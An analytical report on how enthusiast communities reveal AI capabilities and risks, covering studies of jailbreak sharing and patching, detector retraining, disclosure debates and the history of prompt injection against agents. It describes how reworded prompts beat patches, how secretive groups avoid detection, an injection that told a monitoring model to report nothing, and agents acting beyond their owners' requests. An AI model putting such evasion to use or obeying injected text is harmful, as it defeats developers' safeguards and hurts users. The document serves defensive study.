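Mathematics has some data on failures. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* describes a database by Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven in which AI succeeded in only 1–2% of attempts on Erdős problems, mostly the easier ones. DeepMind had similar results, finding new solutions to 4 of 700 problems in January and 9 of 353 in May with a stronger agent. These rates are per attempt or problem, so they don't show how often an announced success is wrong, which is the figure needed to calculate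 precision. That figure may be high, since Bloom describes a growing number of papers of 100 to 200 pages that AI has written and checked and no human has read.

The hindsight objection is therefore right that famous discoveries are weak evidence of how reliable users' claims are in general. It is weaker against any single claim that others can check. The mistake over Problem 333 lasted a few hours and did very little harm, whereas an unread 200-page proof can stay in doubt indefinitely. An observer can follow up many claims that are easy to check, even if many prove false, but should ask for more evidence before acting on claims that are hard to check.

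Skilled users also underestimate models. Lewis first predicted that about 79% of the functions in Snowboard Kids 2 could be decompiled with an LLM's help. Progress stopped at around 75%, "perhaps for good", as Lewis wrote in *The Long Tail of LLM-Assisted Decompilation*. The project later reached 100%, which Lewis credits in *Snowboard Kids 2 is 100% Decompiled* to newer models and four volunteers who helped with the last ten functions. Lewis considers the community more important than any model. When heavy users report that a model has reached its limit, this may be true only until a newer model is released or someone more experienced helps.

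## Jailbreak communities and how their discoveries spread

People who write jailbreaks may want credit for what they find, as amateur mathematicians and game decompilers do. But publishing a jailbreak shows the developer what to block, while the other two groups lose nothing by publishing. Some jailbreak writers share a new prompt with everyone and others keep it within a small group, so an observer may see a jailbreak on the day someone writes it, months later or never.

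### A year of shared jailbreaks

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) gathered prompts that people had shared during ChatGPT's first year, from December 2022 to December 2023. They drew on three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three websites that collect prompts and two existing datasets. To choose the Discord servers, they searched a directory for "ChatGPT", looked at the 20 servers with the most members and kept those with a channel for sharing prompts.

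Shen and colleagues identified jailbreaks mainly by users' own tags, such as "Jailbreak" or "Bypass", and then by manual review. Of 15,140 prompts, 1,405 were jailbreaks, posted by 803 accounts.

A later study, *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025), counted only universal jailbreaks, which work with many different forbidden requests. It checked 2,674 prompts from the data that Shen's team had released, apparently in an expanded version, and only about 35% qualified. The removed prompts included 1,036 from one website, FlowGPT, many of them long role-plays meant to produce explicit content. The figure of 1,405 therefore shows how often people tried to get around ChatGPT's rules, but overstates how many general techniques they had.

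### Occasional authors and persistent ones

Shen and colleagues found that 632 of the 803 accounts (79%) shared a jailbreak only once, and concluded that most jailbreak authors were amateurs. But 28 accounts kept producing jailbreaks for more than 100 days and shared an average of nine each. The most prolific account posted 36 across three Discord servers in 250 days, and quickly moved on from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

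The 28 accounts posted about 250 jailbreaks, at nine each, or 19% of those from sites that recorded who posted them. Accounts that posted only one contributed about 48%. Following the 28 accounts would have been an efficient way to find jailbreaks, since each supplied nine times as many as a one-time poster, but it would have missed about four in five.

An observer also couldn't have identified these accounts in advance, because an account meets the 100-day test only after 100 days, when its first prompts are already old. Persistence doesn't show originality either, because someone can spend months improving or copying other people's prompts. Since one person can use several accounts, some of the apparent one-time authors may have been regulars.

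Watching the places where jailbreaks appear therefore makes more sense for early warning than keeping a fixed list of people. The people behind the persistent accounts are better suited to interviews, because someone who has adapted prompts to three different models can explain why an old trick stopped working, and a one-time author probably can't.

### Most families disappeared quickly

People copy and edit jailbreaks, so Shen and colleagues grouped the prompts into 131 families. They counted the single-character changes needed to turn one prompt into another, linked the pairs that were similar enough, and used a clustering algorithm to find groups of linked prompts.

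About nine in ten families had fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small families appeared in two places, came from two accounts and lasted 42 days, while the larger ones appeared in seven places, came from 24 accounts and lasted 208 days. If reaching nine prompts counts as spreading, an observer who flagged every new family would have been right about 9% of the time, and any method of picking out promising jailbreaks has to beat that baseline.

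The true rate may be higher, because the grouping depends on wording. If someone explains an idea to a friend who then writes a prompt from scratch, the two prompts will probably fall into different families even though the idea has spread.

Shen and colleagues suggest that effective jailbreaks spread and ineffective ones disappear, but their tests support this only weakly. On the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, prompts from the large families of jailbreaks got an answer to a forbidden question 68.5% of the time, compared with 64.4% for a sample of 129 prompts from the other families. Sixteen of those 129 worked more than 95% of the time; eight came from Discord, six from websites and two from Reddit. A monitor that ranked jailbreaks by popularity would have missed many strong ones.

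### From private chats to public websites

During most of 2023, jailbreaks started on Reddit or Discord and later spread to websites that collect prompts. On average, they reached those websites 23 days after first appearing on Reddit or Discord. The oldest large family of jailbreaks, built around the "DAN" character, first appeared in the data on a Reddit forum on 8 January 2023. Variants appeared in other Reddit forums and on Discord about a month later.

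Someone reading the forums would have had about three weeks' notice of which jailbreaks would appear on the websites. This is useful because the websites made jailbreaks easy to find and copy. The full lead time before widespread use is unknown, because the study recorded when people posted prompts but had no data on how many others then used them.

One family of prompts, which Shen and colleagues call "Anarchy", spread much more slowly. Its prompts tended to draw unethical answers. It took 109 days to get from Discord to the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. The researchers found Discord users explicitly asking others not to post the prompts on public platforms, to avoid detection, and concluded that the delay may have been intentional.

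The whole family was active in the data for 159 days, from 3 April to 9 September 2023. Someone monitoring only Reddit would have discovered it 17 days before the end of that period, when its users had already had nearly five months to try it.

Even this case probably understates how well secrecy can work. The servers in the study had listed themselves in a public directory and the researchers could join them, so the data exclude groups that admit only people they know. Average lags also leave out the most successful secrets, because a family that never reached a second platform has no lag to record.

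The usual route also changed within the year. From September 2023, websites supplied more than 75% of new jailbreaks, and two of the newest large families appeared only on FlowGPT. Users had begun to package a prompt with a model as a ready-made service and advertise it on the forums, much as criminals sell access to jailbroken models. Anyone who had learned in the spring to watch Reddit and Discord for early signs would have needed to watch these websites instead by autumn.

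### How long OpenAI's patch held

To find out how quickly developers responded, Shen and colleagues ran the same jailbreaks on three dated versions of GPT-3.5. They had GPT-4 write 30 questions for each of 13 topics that OpenAI's policy restricted, from malicious software to legal advice. They combined each question with five prompts from each of the 11 main families and repeated every combination five times, making 107,250 attempts. An attempt succeeded if the model answered the question instead of refusing or evading it.

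| Share of questions answered | March 2023 | June 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No jailbreak | 41.0% | 41.3% | 41.6% |
| Main families, average | 68.5% | 67.1% | 10.3% |
| Main families, best prompt | 99.8% | 99.7% | 47.7% |
| Other families, average | 64.4% | 61.4% | 16.2% |
| Other families, best prompt | 100% | 100% | 86.7% |

Almost nothing changed between March and June, although the DAN prompt had been public since January. The sharp drop came in November, ten months after that prompt first appeared in the data. These were fixed versions of the model, so OpenAI may have blocked some prompts in ChatGPT itself sooner.

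The November version seems to have recognised the prompts themselves. When the researchers attached an old jailbreak to a harmless question, such as what 1 plus 1 equals, the model still refused. This kind of defence stops people who copy a well-known prompt, but it was easy to get around. Small changes to the wording raised the best prompt's success rate from 47.7% to 85.7%. Improving a blocked prompt usually took fewer than ten rewordings.

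The patch therefore affected novices much more than skilled users. Last month's favourite jailbreak would no longer have worked for someone who simply pasted it in, but anyone willing to experiment for an hour could probably have restored it. After a patch, fewer people have a working jailbreak, and observers can learn the most from those who still do.

The less popular families also survived the patch better. Three of their prompts, two from Discord and one from FlowGPT, still worked more than 80% of the time in November. One likely reason is that OpenAI had seen fewer examples of them. If so, a developer that collects only the most widely shared jailbreaks will fix those and miss the rest.

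Activity on the forums was a poor guide to progress. The average jailbreak grew longer over the year, with peaks in the three months when OpenAI released updated models, perhaps because users were adding text to overcome new defences. But longer prompts were not clearly more successful, as the correlation between length and success was 0.156, which could be due to chance.

### Keeping detectors up to date

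Developers can also use a detector, a separate and usually smaller model that reads each prompt and flags likely jailbreaks. Retraining a detector takes far less time than retraining the main model. Piet and colleagues studied how quickly detectors go out of date, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023.

Many of the jailbreaks came from archived copies of JailbreakChat, a website where users voted for prompts that worked. The archive shows how many votes each prompt had, but not how many people used it. Piet and colleagues filled the gap by assuming that there are two kinds of user. Novices choose among the prompts in proportion to their total votes, because they find whatever is well known. Experienced users choose in proportion to how fast each prompt is gaining votes, because they follow what is new. If prompt i has v<sub>i</sub> votes and is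 gaining g<sub>i</sub> a day, the chances of choosing it are:

- for a novice, v<sub>i</sub> divided by the sum of all prompts' votes
- for an experienced user, g<sub>i</sub> divided by the sum of all prompts' daily gains

Both sums leave out negative values. Suppose an old prompt has 950 votes and gains 5 a day, while a new one has 50 votes and gains 20 a day. A novice picks the new prompt 5% of the time (50/1,000), and an experienced user picks it 80% of the time (20/25). Piet and colleagues simulated half of the choices each way, so the new prompt would account for 42.5% of use.

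Nobody observed these two groups, and the even split and both rules are assumptions, so the data can't show that experienced users move first. The researchers also dated each jailbreak from the day its votes peaked and discarded everything earlier, which was reasonable for testing a detector but removed the weeks that matter most for early warning. The model is still a sensible hypothesis for a developer to test against its own records of who sent which prompt and when. If it is right, a prompt's growth is a better early signal than its popularity.

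The results on detectors are firmer. Piet and colleagues trained a detector on the first month of data and didn't update it. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. They then tried retraining the detector every week on new prompts labelled by the previous week's version, treating those labels as correct. With the false-alarm rate held at one harmless prompt in 1,000, the retrained detector missed 0.3% of jailbreaks, compared with about 4% for the fixed one. Retraining on correct labels every week did no better.

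The detector didn't get worse by training on its own mistakes, as it easily could have, because most new jailbreaks were similar enough to old ones for the previous week's version to recognise. This makes reading forums less valuable for routine defence, since software can learn to detect most of the jailbreaks posted there without human help. People's time is better spent on jailbreaks unlike any seen before.

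For those, Piet and colleagues built a second tool. It starts with prompts that have already drawn a harmful reply, separates the request from the text around it, and tests whether that text also unlocks other kinds of harm. The tool missed 4.1% of successful jailbreaks and raised false alarms on 1% of harmless prompts, which made it less accurate overall than the retrained detector. But it caught some computer-generated attacks that the detector had missed, so it is useful for deciding what an analyst should read.

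Both tools have a weakness against secretive groups. The study assumed that attackers don't know about the detector, or at least don't design prompts to avoid it, and it covered only jailbreaks that fit into a single message. Piet and colleagues argue that if the second tool misses a jailbreak at first, it will soon catch it as more people use that jailbreak. That argument holds for a prompt with thousands of users, but a group like the one behind "Anarchy" gives the tool far fewer chances to catch its jailbreaks.

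### Claims against a new model in June 2026

By 2026 the best-known jailbreakers were publicly claiming to have jailbroken new models almost as soon as developers released them. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. It shares an underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 has more safeguards, including classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests or replies.

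Shortly after Fable 5's release, someone known online as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" the model. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny reported getting useful information from it about hacking, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, and posted screenshots and what Pliny presented as the model's hidden instructions.

Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak. It accepted that people can prompt a model into continuing after it has refused, and described this as a long-standing limitation of nearly all language models. But it said that its classifiers work separately from the model, so getting past a refusal doesn't switch them off. It also said that some of Pliny's examples had not come from Fable 5, that the others contained only general information that was already public, and that a review of recent use found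 no sign that anyone had got dangerous material past the safeguards.

The two sides agree that a persistent user can get past the model's refusals, but they disagree about whether Pliny got anything dangerous. Anthropic has the usage records needed to settle this, but it also has a commercial interest in the answer. SecurityWeek reports no independent check, so Pliny's claim is best treated as unconfirmed. Obtaining the model's hidden instructions proves little, since Anthropic publishes them and doesn't count their disclosure as a security risk.

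A second jailbreak, found by researchers at Amazon, had much larger consequences. It got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June, after learning of the researchers' report, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it shut down both models for everyone.

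In this case, Anthropic confirmed that the method worked and disputed only how much it mattered. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the vulnerabilities as minor and already known. Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit.

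The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). It also trained a new classifier, which blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic admits that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*).

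This was much faster than in 2023, when GPT-3.5 was still vulnerable to old prompts months after they became public. But the circumstances were unusual, because Anthropic could not sell its best models until the government was satisfied. The 99% figure also applies only to the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic aimed the classifier at a type of behaviour, so it may hold up better against reworded prompts than OpenAI's patch did.

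Neither episode involved a universal jailbreak. Government agencies, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams had spent thousands of hours looking for one before the release, and Anthropic said on 30 June 2026 that nobody had yet found one. The month's results were mixed for an early-warning programme, because the famous jailbreaker's quick signal remains unconfirmed and someone monitoring jailbreak forums would not have been watching the company researchers who made the confirmed finding.

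### Publishing a jailbreak or reporting it privately

People who find a jailbreak have to decide whom to tell. The long-standing practice with software flaws is to warn the maker privately, allow time for a repair and then publish. This practice suits jailbreaks less well because a developer can rarely close one completely. Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and that software flaws are generally easier to patch.

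This difference strengthens the case for keeping new methods private. Publishing a jailbreak makes it available to people who could not have written it, and the GPT-3.5 tests suggest that they could keep using reworded versions after a patch. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which Mitchell (2026) covered in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* in early July, reflects this view. One of its four criteria is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets the maximum score, and one that a trusted person keeps confidential gets zero. Anthropic also opened a channel on HackerOne, a service for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit jailbreaks of Fable 5.

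Supporters of publication can point to how developers have handled private reports. Shen and colleagues sent their findings to OpenAI, three other model developers and FlowGPT. By the time they submitted their paper, only one developer, LMSYS, had acknowledged the findings, although FlowGPT's security team was investigating. Jailbreaks also tend to work on more than one company's models. The best prompts in the study, most written for ChatGPT, succeeded 91–97% of the time on four models from other developers, so a private warning to OpenAI alone would have left users of those models exposed.

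Publication also lets outsiders check a developer's claims. When a jailbreaker reports privately and the company dismisses the report, nobody else can tell who is right. Pliny's screenshots at least gave other people something to examine. Researchers also need examples, and Piet and colleagues released their dataset, arguing that its techniques were already public and the benefit to defenders outweighed the risk.

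Distinguishing old jailbreaks from new ones resolves much of this disagreement. Withholding a prompt that thousands of people have already copied protects hardly anyone and makes research harder. Early publication of a new method that opens up many dangerous abilities could do serious damage, and the arguments for openness can mostly be met in other ways. The finder can warn every affected developer and announce that the flaw exists without describing it. An independent body can then test the claim. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation did something similar for Fable 5 when it tested the old and new safeguards, and according to Anthropic it agreed that they were extremely strong.

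Private reporting does make public forums less useful for tracking jailbreaks. As skilled people increasingly report jailbreaks directly to developers, the forums will contain fewer new ones even if people are discovering as many as before. A fall in public posts could then be mistaken for an improvement in safety. To prevent this mistake, developers would have to publish how many private reports they receive and how serious they are, without the details.

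### A gap in the safeguards or a sign of harm

A working jailbreak proves that a safeguard has a gap. Whether that gap leads to harm depends on what the safeguard blocks, and much of what developers restrict is not especially dangerous. In Shen and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5 answered 97% of the questions about political lobbying without a jailbreak and 90% with one, because some jailbreaks confused it. For questions about illegal activity, however, jailbreaks raised the share answered from 5% to 52%. The study didn't measure whether those answers would help a criminal do anything new.

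Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks starts with how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. If it takes them no further, the rating is zero and the assessment stops. Otherwise, the rating also depends on how many kinds of attack the jailbreak enables, how much work is needed to turn it into an attack, and how easily others can get hold of it.

The answer to the first question changes over time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw before anyone knew of it would have been serious. The same jailbreak would rate zero today because every security scanner detects Log4Shell. By this standard Amazon's method looks minor, since much weaker models could do the same work, although that judgement comes from the company whose model was at issue.

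The scale is an early draft and covers only hacking, so it leaves out fraud that involves no hacking. A scammer may benefit more from a fluent, compliant model than from secret knowledge. Comparing a model's answer with public information would understate the harm from such fraud, because the advantage comes from speed and volume.

Jailbreak communities provide useful warnings about flaws in safeguards but are a poor guide to criminal use. Most of their prompts stop being used within weeks, many serve only to produce explicit fiction, and the groups that most want to avoid notice are the hardest to observe. But a harmless jailbreak that extracts only public information from one model may extract new and dangerous information from a more capable successor, so developers have reason to record minor jailbreaks and retest them on every new model before release.

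## Communities that build and run agents

Unlike jailbreakers, people who build agents usually want them to do ordinary work, such as writing software or sorting email, with as little supervision as possible. Hobbyists ran models this way about two years before coding agents became popular products. Outsiders also found early on that an agent may follow instructions hidden in the text it reads. This is the main security problem with agents, and developers still can't fully fix it.

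### Auto-GPT and BabyAGI

Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a video game company, released Auto-GPT on 30 March 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. The user gave the program a role, an objective and up to five smaller goals. Auto-GPT prompted GPT-4 to choose a first step, carried it out with a tool such as a web browser, and included the result in the prompt for the next step. BabyAGI, which the investor Yohei Nakajima released at about the same time, worked from a to-do list. It did the first task, used the result to add new tasks, then reordered the list by priority.

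Auto-GPT became the top trending project on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. People tried using it for market research, podcast outlines and recipes. One version, ChaosGPT, had instructions to destroy humanity. It reportedly looked up nuclear weapons and tweeted rude remarks about people.

The agents often failed. They repeated subtasks endlessly because they had no lasting record of doing them, and they built on facts the model had invented. When a Wired journalist asked Auto-GPT for a public figure's email address, it couldn't find the right one. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, blamed the model's limited context window, the amount of text it can take in at once.

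Failed runs were also expensive. GPT-4 cost at least $0.03 per 1,000 tokens read and $0.06 per 1,000 written. At those prices, a step that read 6,000 tokens and wrote 500 cost 21 cents, so an agent that repeated the same actions for 50 steps cost $10.50 and produced nothing.

Small errors also accumulate over long jobs, as they did in GPT-3's multiplication. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 50 steps without a mistake only 8% of the time, but at 99.9% accuracy per step, it does so 95% of the time. Success on long jobs can therefore stay low for years and then rise quickly, which makes it hard to predict when the rise will come, even for someone who is sure that agents will improve.

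By late 2025, models were much better at long tasks. Anthropic cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours about half the time. Anthropic also reports that the share of GitHub projects with signs of coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025, and that Claude Code users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. So agents became common among programmers roughly two and a half to three years after Auto-GPT.

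A prediction in April 2023 that many people would soon hand their work to agents would have looked wrong at the end of 2024 but right in 2026. The enthusiasm for Auto-GPT correctly showed what people wanted, but the complaints were more useful to a developer because they showed that memory, checking and cost had to improve first.

### Loops that run overnight

In about May 2025, Geoffrey Huntley, an Australian programmer, was frustrated at having to review a coding agent's every error and tell it to continue. According to VentureBeat, his solution was a five-line script, which he named after Ralph Wiggum, a dim but persistent character in The Simpsons. The script gives the agent a file of instructions and restarts it with the same file whenever it stops.

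Experienced users thought this differed from Auto-GPT in its design as well as in having a better model. Dex (2026) argues in *A Brief History of Ralph* that the main point of the design is to divide the work into small pieces and give each one a fresh context window. The agent can find its earlier work in the project's files, so it doesn't have to keep everything in one long prompt. Automatic tests can check whether the latest piece works, which Auto-GPT had no way to do for most of its tasks.

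Dex, who runs the AI engineering company HumanLayer, first saw the loop in June 2025 at a meeting of about 15 people. Huntley described livestreaming an agent as it programmed overnight while he slept. The method was already known to "overbake", meaning that a loop left running too long adds things nobody asked for, such as encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Huntley published the script in July. In August, Dex and a colleague reported that a similar loop had produced six code repositories overnight.

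Dex's other experiments that summer were less successful. In one, an agent wrote the specifications for a productivity app and a second agent built it. Dex read neither the specifications nor the code, and the result was poor. In another, Dex and an engineer spent about an hour writing coding standards, then left an agent running in a loop for six hours to apply them to an existing project. Colleagues mostly liked the result but never merged it, because it soon conflicted with other people's changes. The agent could produce changes faster than the team could merge them, so running it for longer would not have helped. HumanLayer now runs such a loop once a night and merges one small improvement each morning.

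Anthropic released an official plugin for these loops in December 2025, about seven months after Huntley wrote his first script and five months after he published it. The user chooses a phrase that the agent must output when the job is done. If the agent tries to stop without outputting it, the plugin sends the original prompt again. Dex found that the plugin failed in confusing ways unless the user turned off permission requests, and objected that it kept the agent running but left out the original loop's fresh context windows.

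If Dex is right, Anthropic built in a session that keeps going, which is easiest to see in usage records, but left out what made the loop work. A long conversation with Huntley would have been more informative than measuring session length. Neither account includes when Anthropic's own staff began running such loops, so it is unclear whether the company learned about them from outsiders.

Other users who adopted the plugin also took on its risks. A loop given an impossible task keeps spending money until something stops it, so the documentation advises setting a maximum number of rounds. Loops also work best when the agent doesn't have to ask permission for each action, which means it could delete the user's files by mistake. VentureBeat reports that experts advise running loops on disposable virtual machines. It also repeats a claim that a developer completed a $50,000 contract for $297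 in model costs, but the claim comes from the plugin's own documentation and doesn't show how many similar attempts failed.

### Many agents at once

Other enthusiasts ran several agents in parallel and wrote software to coordinate them. On 5 February 2026 Anthropic added "agent teams" to Claude Code, in which a lead agent divides a project among others that might research, debug and write code at the same time. Fortune (2026) reported that these agents could also message one another to coordinate their work. Osmani (2026) writes in *Claude Code Swarms* that people had already been coordinating agents with community tools such as Conductor and Gas Town.

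The feature was a research preview that users had to turn on in a settings file. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI had released a desktop version of Codex three days earlier, so competition probably encouraged both companies to move quickly. Users were also not ahead of every company, since Huntley's talk in June 2025 covered agents that delegated to subagents in Amp, a commercial coding tool.

Usage records showed that four months after agent teams appeared, most Codex users outside OpenAI still ran only one agent at a time. The date a vendor builds in a practice is therefore a poor guide to when it becomes common. Each parallel agent also adds to the work a person has to review, so most people may have no reason to run several agents until they can trust the results of one.

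### The discovery of prompt injection

Agents that run for hours read a lot of text written by strangers, including web pages, emails and bug reports. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker puts instructions in that text and the model follows them. Unlike a jailbreak, this can let the attacker take control of someone else's agent.

The weakness arises when programmers send a language model their own instructions and a customer's text as one piece of text. A translation service, for example, might send "Translate the following text from English to French", followed by whatever its customer typed. On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside showed publicly that GPT-3 would follow an instruction in the customer's text to ignore the directions above it and output a boast instead.

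The next day, Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, by analogy with SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a form. People soon tried to defend against the attack. Goodside warned the model that the text might contain tricks, but this did not help. Goodside then put the customer's text in quotation marks in a fixed format, and Brian Mastenbrook found a way round that. Some people suggested having a second model look for attacks, but Marco Buono wrote an attack that also told the second model to report nothing wrong.

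Jonathan Cefalu of Preamble, a small AI security company, privately reported prompt injection in GPT-3 to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, and OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes, according to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (Selvi, 2022) also describes the report as private until September, four months later. Ten days after Cefalu's report, an anonymous Twitter user asked whether a "prompt-injection attack" might work on services built on GPT-3. Willison (2025) later credited that user with coining the term.

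On 15 September 2022, four days after Goodside's demonstration, the recruitment company Remoteli.io released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to reply to posts about remote work. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 352* records that users hijacked it the same day. They got it to reveal its instructions and to say it would overthrow the president for failing to support remote work. Cefalu released the May report a week later, explaining in a comment on a post by the security expert Schneier (2022) that people were now using the attack for real.

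It is unclear from these accounts how much Cefalu, Goodside or the anonymous user used GPT-3, so the case is evidence for listening to curious outsiders but not specifically for watching heavy users. OpenAI learned little from Goodside's demonstration, but it was news to the many programmers who were building products on GPT-3 and had never seen Cefalu's report.

### More than three years of unused warning

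The Remoteli.io attack was a prank. For the next few years, the best-known attacks on deployed products were mostly demonstrations by researchers. In 2023 one researcher showed that sharing a document containing hidden instructions with a user of Google's chatbot Bard could make Bard send the user's earlier conversations to an outside server. In 2025 Aim Labs reported that a single email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak company data, even if the recipient clicked on nothing. Microsoft fixed the flaw and knew of no affected customers.

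A more serious attack hit users of the coding tool Cline on 17 February 2026. Cline used a Claude-powered bot to sort bug reports from the public, and an unknown attacker took control of it by putting instructions in the title of a report. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, the attacker then planted files in temporary storage used by the project's automated processes and obtained a credential for publishing new versions of Cline. The attacker's version secretly installed another agent, OpenClaw, on the user's computer.

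LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) relays a count of about 4,000 downloads in eight hours. Some may have been repeat or automated, so the number of people affected is uncertain. Cline withdrew the version the same day, said OpenClaw itself was not malicious, and found no evidence that users' data had leaked.

Goodside demonstrated the general problem three years and five months before this attack, and Cefalu reported it privately three years and nine months before. Cline's users had only eight days' warning of the specific flaw in Cline's bot, which the security researcher Adnan Khan published on 9 February, according to Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026).

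Developers had plenty of time to address prompt injection, but they had no fix for it. Programmers stop SQL injection by sending the database its commands and the user's text separately, so that the database treats the text only as data. Language models have no equally reliable way to keep the two apart. An editing version of GPT-3 already had separate fields for instructions and text, and it was vulnerable too. Four days after proposing the name, Willison (2022) admitted in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that he had no reliable defence. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that there may never be a complete one. Partial defences are weak against a persistent attacker, because even a small chance of success per attempt adds up over hundreds of tries.

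The lack of victims also made the problem easy to postpone. About 14 months after naming prompt injection, Willison told the analyst firm RedMonk that he knew of nobody who had lost money to it, and that he expected people to ignore it until there was a "headline-grabbing attack". He also complained that companies confused security with stopping models from saying offensive things. A 27-page document that Meta had just published on AI safety mentioned prompt injection once, and defined it as an attempt to get around content restrictions, which is closer to a jailbreak.

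Meanwhile, companies were keen to sell assistants that could take actions. OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025. In *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, Willison (2025) criticised the launch announcement for giving few details of how the company was addressing prompt injection. OpenAI's head of security then published a longer explanation.

The lack of a cure only partly excuses developers, who could still have limited the damage. Google closed the route by which Bard leaked conversations, although Willison told RedMonk that OpenAI had declined to close a similar one in ChatGPT. A bot that reads bug reports from strangers doesn't need a path to the credentials for publishing software, and anyone who took the 2022 demonstrations seriously could have built Cline's bot without one.

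### OpenClaw and Moltbook

In the RedMonk interview, Willison described an imaginary assistant called Marvin with access to its owner's email. A stranger could email the owner and tell Marvin to find password-reset links, forward them and delete the evidence. Willison doubted that anyone could safely build such an assistant until somebody solved prompt injection, but two years later enthusiasts were installing one at home.

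In November 2025, the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published the software now called OpenClaw. It runs on the user's computer, connects to a model such as Claude or GPT, and takes instructions through messaging apps such as Telegram and Signal. Users gave it access to their email accounts, calendars and messages. It also uses "skills", folders of written instructions for particular tasks, which people can publish for others to install.

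By 2 March 2026, GitHub users had given OpenClaw 247,000 stars and made 47,700 copies of its code. Neither figure shows how many people ran the agent, because users can star or copy code without running it. Those who ran it were probably delegating tasks that most other users did not yet give to agents. In Anthropic's records from around the same time, software engineering made up nearly half of the actions by agents that customers had built on its models. No other field accounted for more than a few percent, and only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible.

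Problems appeared quickly. In January, Cisco researchers tested a third-party skill and found that it sent data elsewhere and injected instructions without the user's knowledge. They also found that the site offering skills did too little to keep malicious ones out. Badly configured installations could expose private information. One of OpenClaw's maintainers warned that if you can't use a command line, it is "far too dangerous of a project for you to use safely".

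Some agents did things their owners had not asked for, even though no attacker was involved. Jack Luo, a computer science student, told an OpenClaw agent to explore what it could do and join websites for agents. Luo later discovered that it had created a dating profile and was screening possible matches. Luo's own instructions were vague enough to permit this. A filter for prompt injection would not catch it, because the agent was not obeying a stranger.

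Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a forum where only agents were supposed to post, in late January 2026. It was a risky place to send an agent with access to private email, because any post could contain instructions for the agents reading it. Within days, 404 Media reported that an exposed database allowed anyone to take control of any agent on the site.

Journalists soon found people posing as agents on Moltbook, which had seemed to offer a rare view of how agents behave among themselves. The site at first had no way to check that a poster was an agent. In February it added a test to keep humans out. A strange conversation from the first week might therefore be a human joke rather than evidence of what agents do unprompted.

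Companies and governments reacted within months. Steinberger announced in mid-February that he was joining OpenAI, and a foundation took over the project. By mid-March, Tencent and Z.ai in China had announced services based on OpenClaw, while the Chinese government was restricting its use in state agencies, state-owned companies and banks. In February, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared OpenClaw to a virus, but by May the company was testing its own product based on it. Meta now owns Moltbook.

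OpenClaw 2.0, released on 30 August, was easier to install and had a redesigned interface, but The Register found that it still stored passwords unencrypted and did not automatically isolate untrusted code from the rest of the computer. Seven months after the first warnings, people with less technical knowledge could therefore take on much the same risks.

### When each practice and its risk arrived

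| Practice | Enthusiasts | Other users | Risk | When the risk reached other users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that choose their own steps | March 2023 | Late 2025, among programmers | Endless repetition, invented facts, high costs | With the practice |
| Unattended loops | May 2025 | December 2025, through Anthropic's plugin | Unread code, deleted files, high costs | With the practice |
| Several agents at once | Before February 2026 | Still a minority in June 2026 | More work than people can review | With the practice |
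| Assistants with access to email | November 2025 | March 2026, through companies' services | Leaks, malicious skills, unrequested actions | From early 2026 |
| Software that acts on strangers' text | By May 2022 | September 2022, through public bots | Prompt injection | February 2026, in the Cline attack |

Agents took more than two years to spread from enthusiasts to ordinary programmers, while loops reached a vendor's product in seven months and email assistants did so in about four. Three famous cases are too few to show that lead times are getting shorter. A better explanation for the difference is that Auto-GPT's users had to wait for better models, whereas Huntley and Steinberger were using models that could already do the work. If a different script or clearer instructions would fix an early user's failures, the practice could spread within months. If every skilled user fails in the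 same way, the practice will probably have to wait for a new model, and nobody can predict from users' behaviour when that model will arrive.

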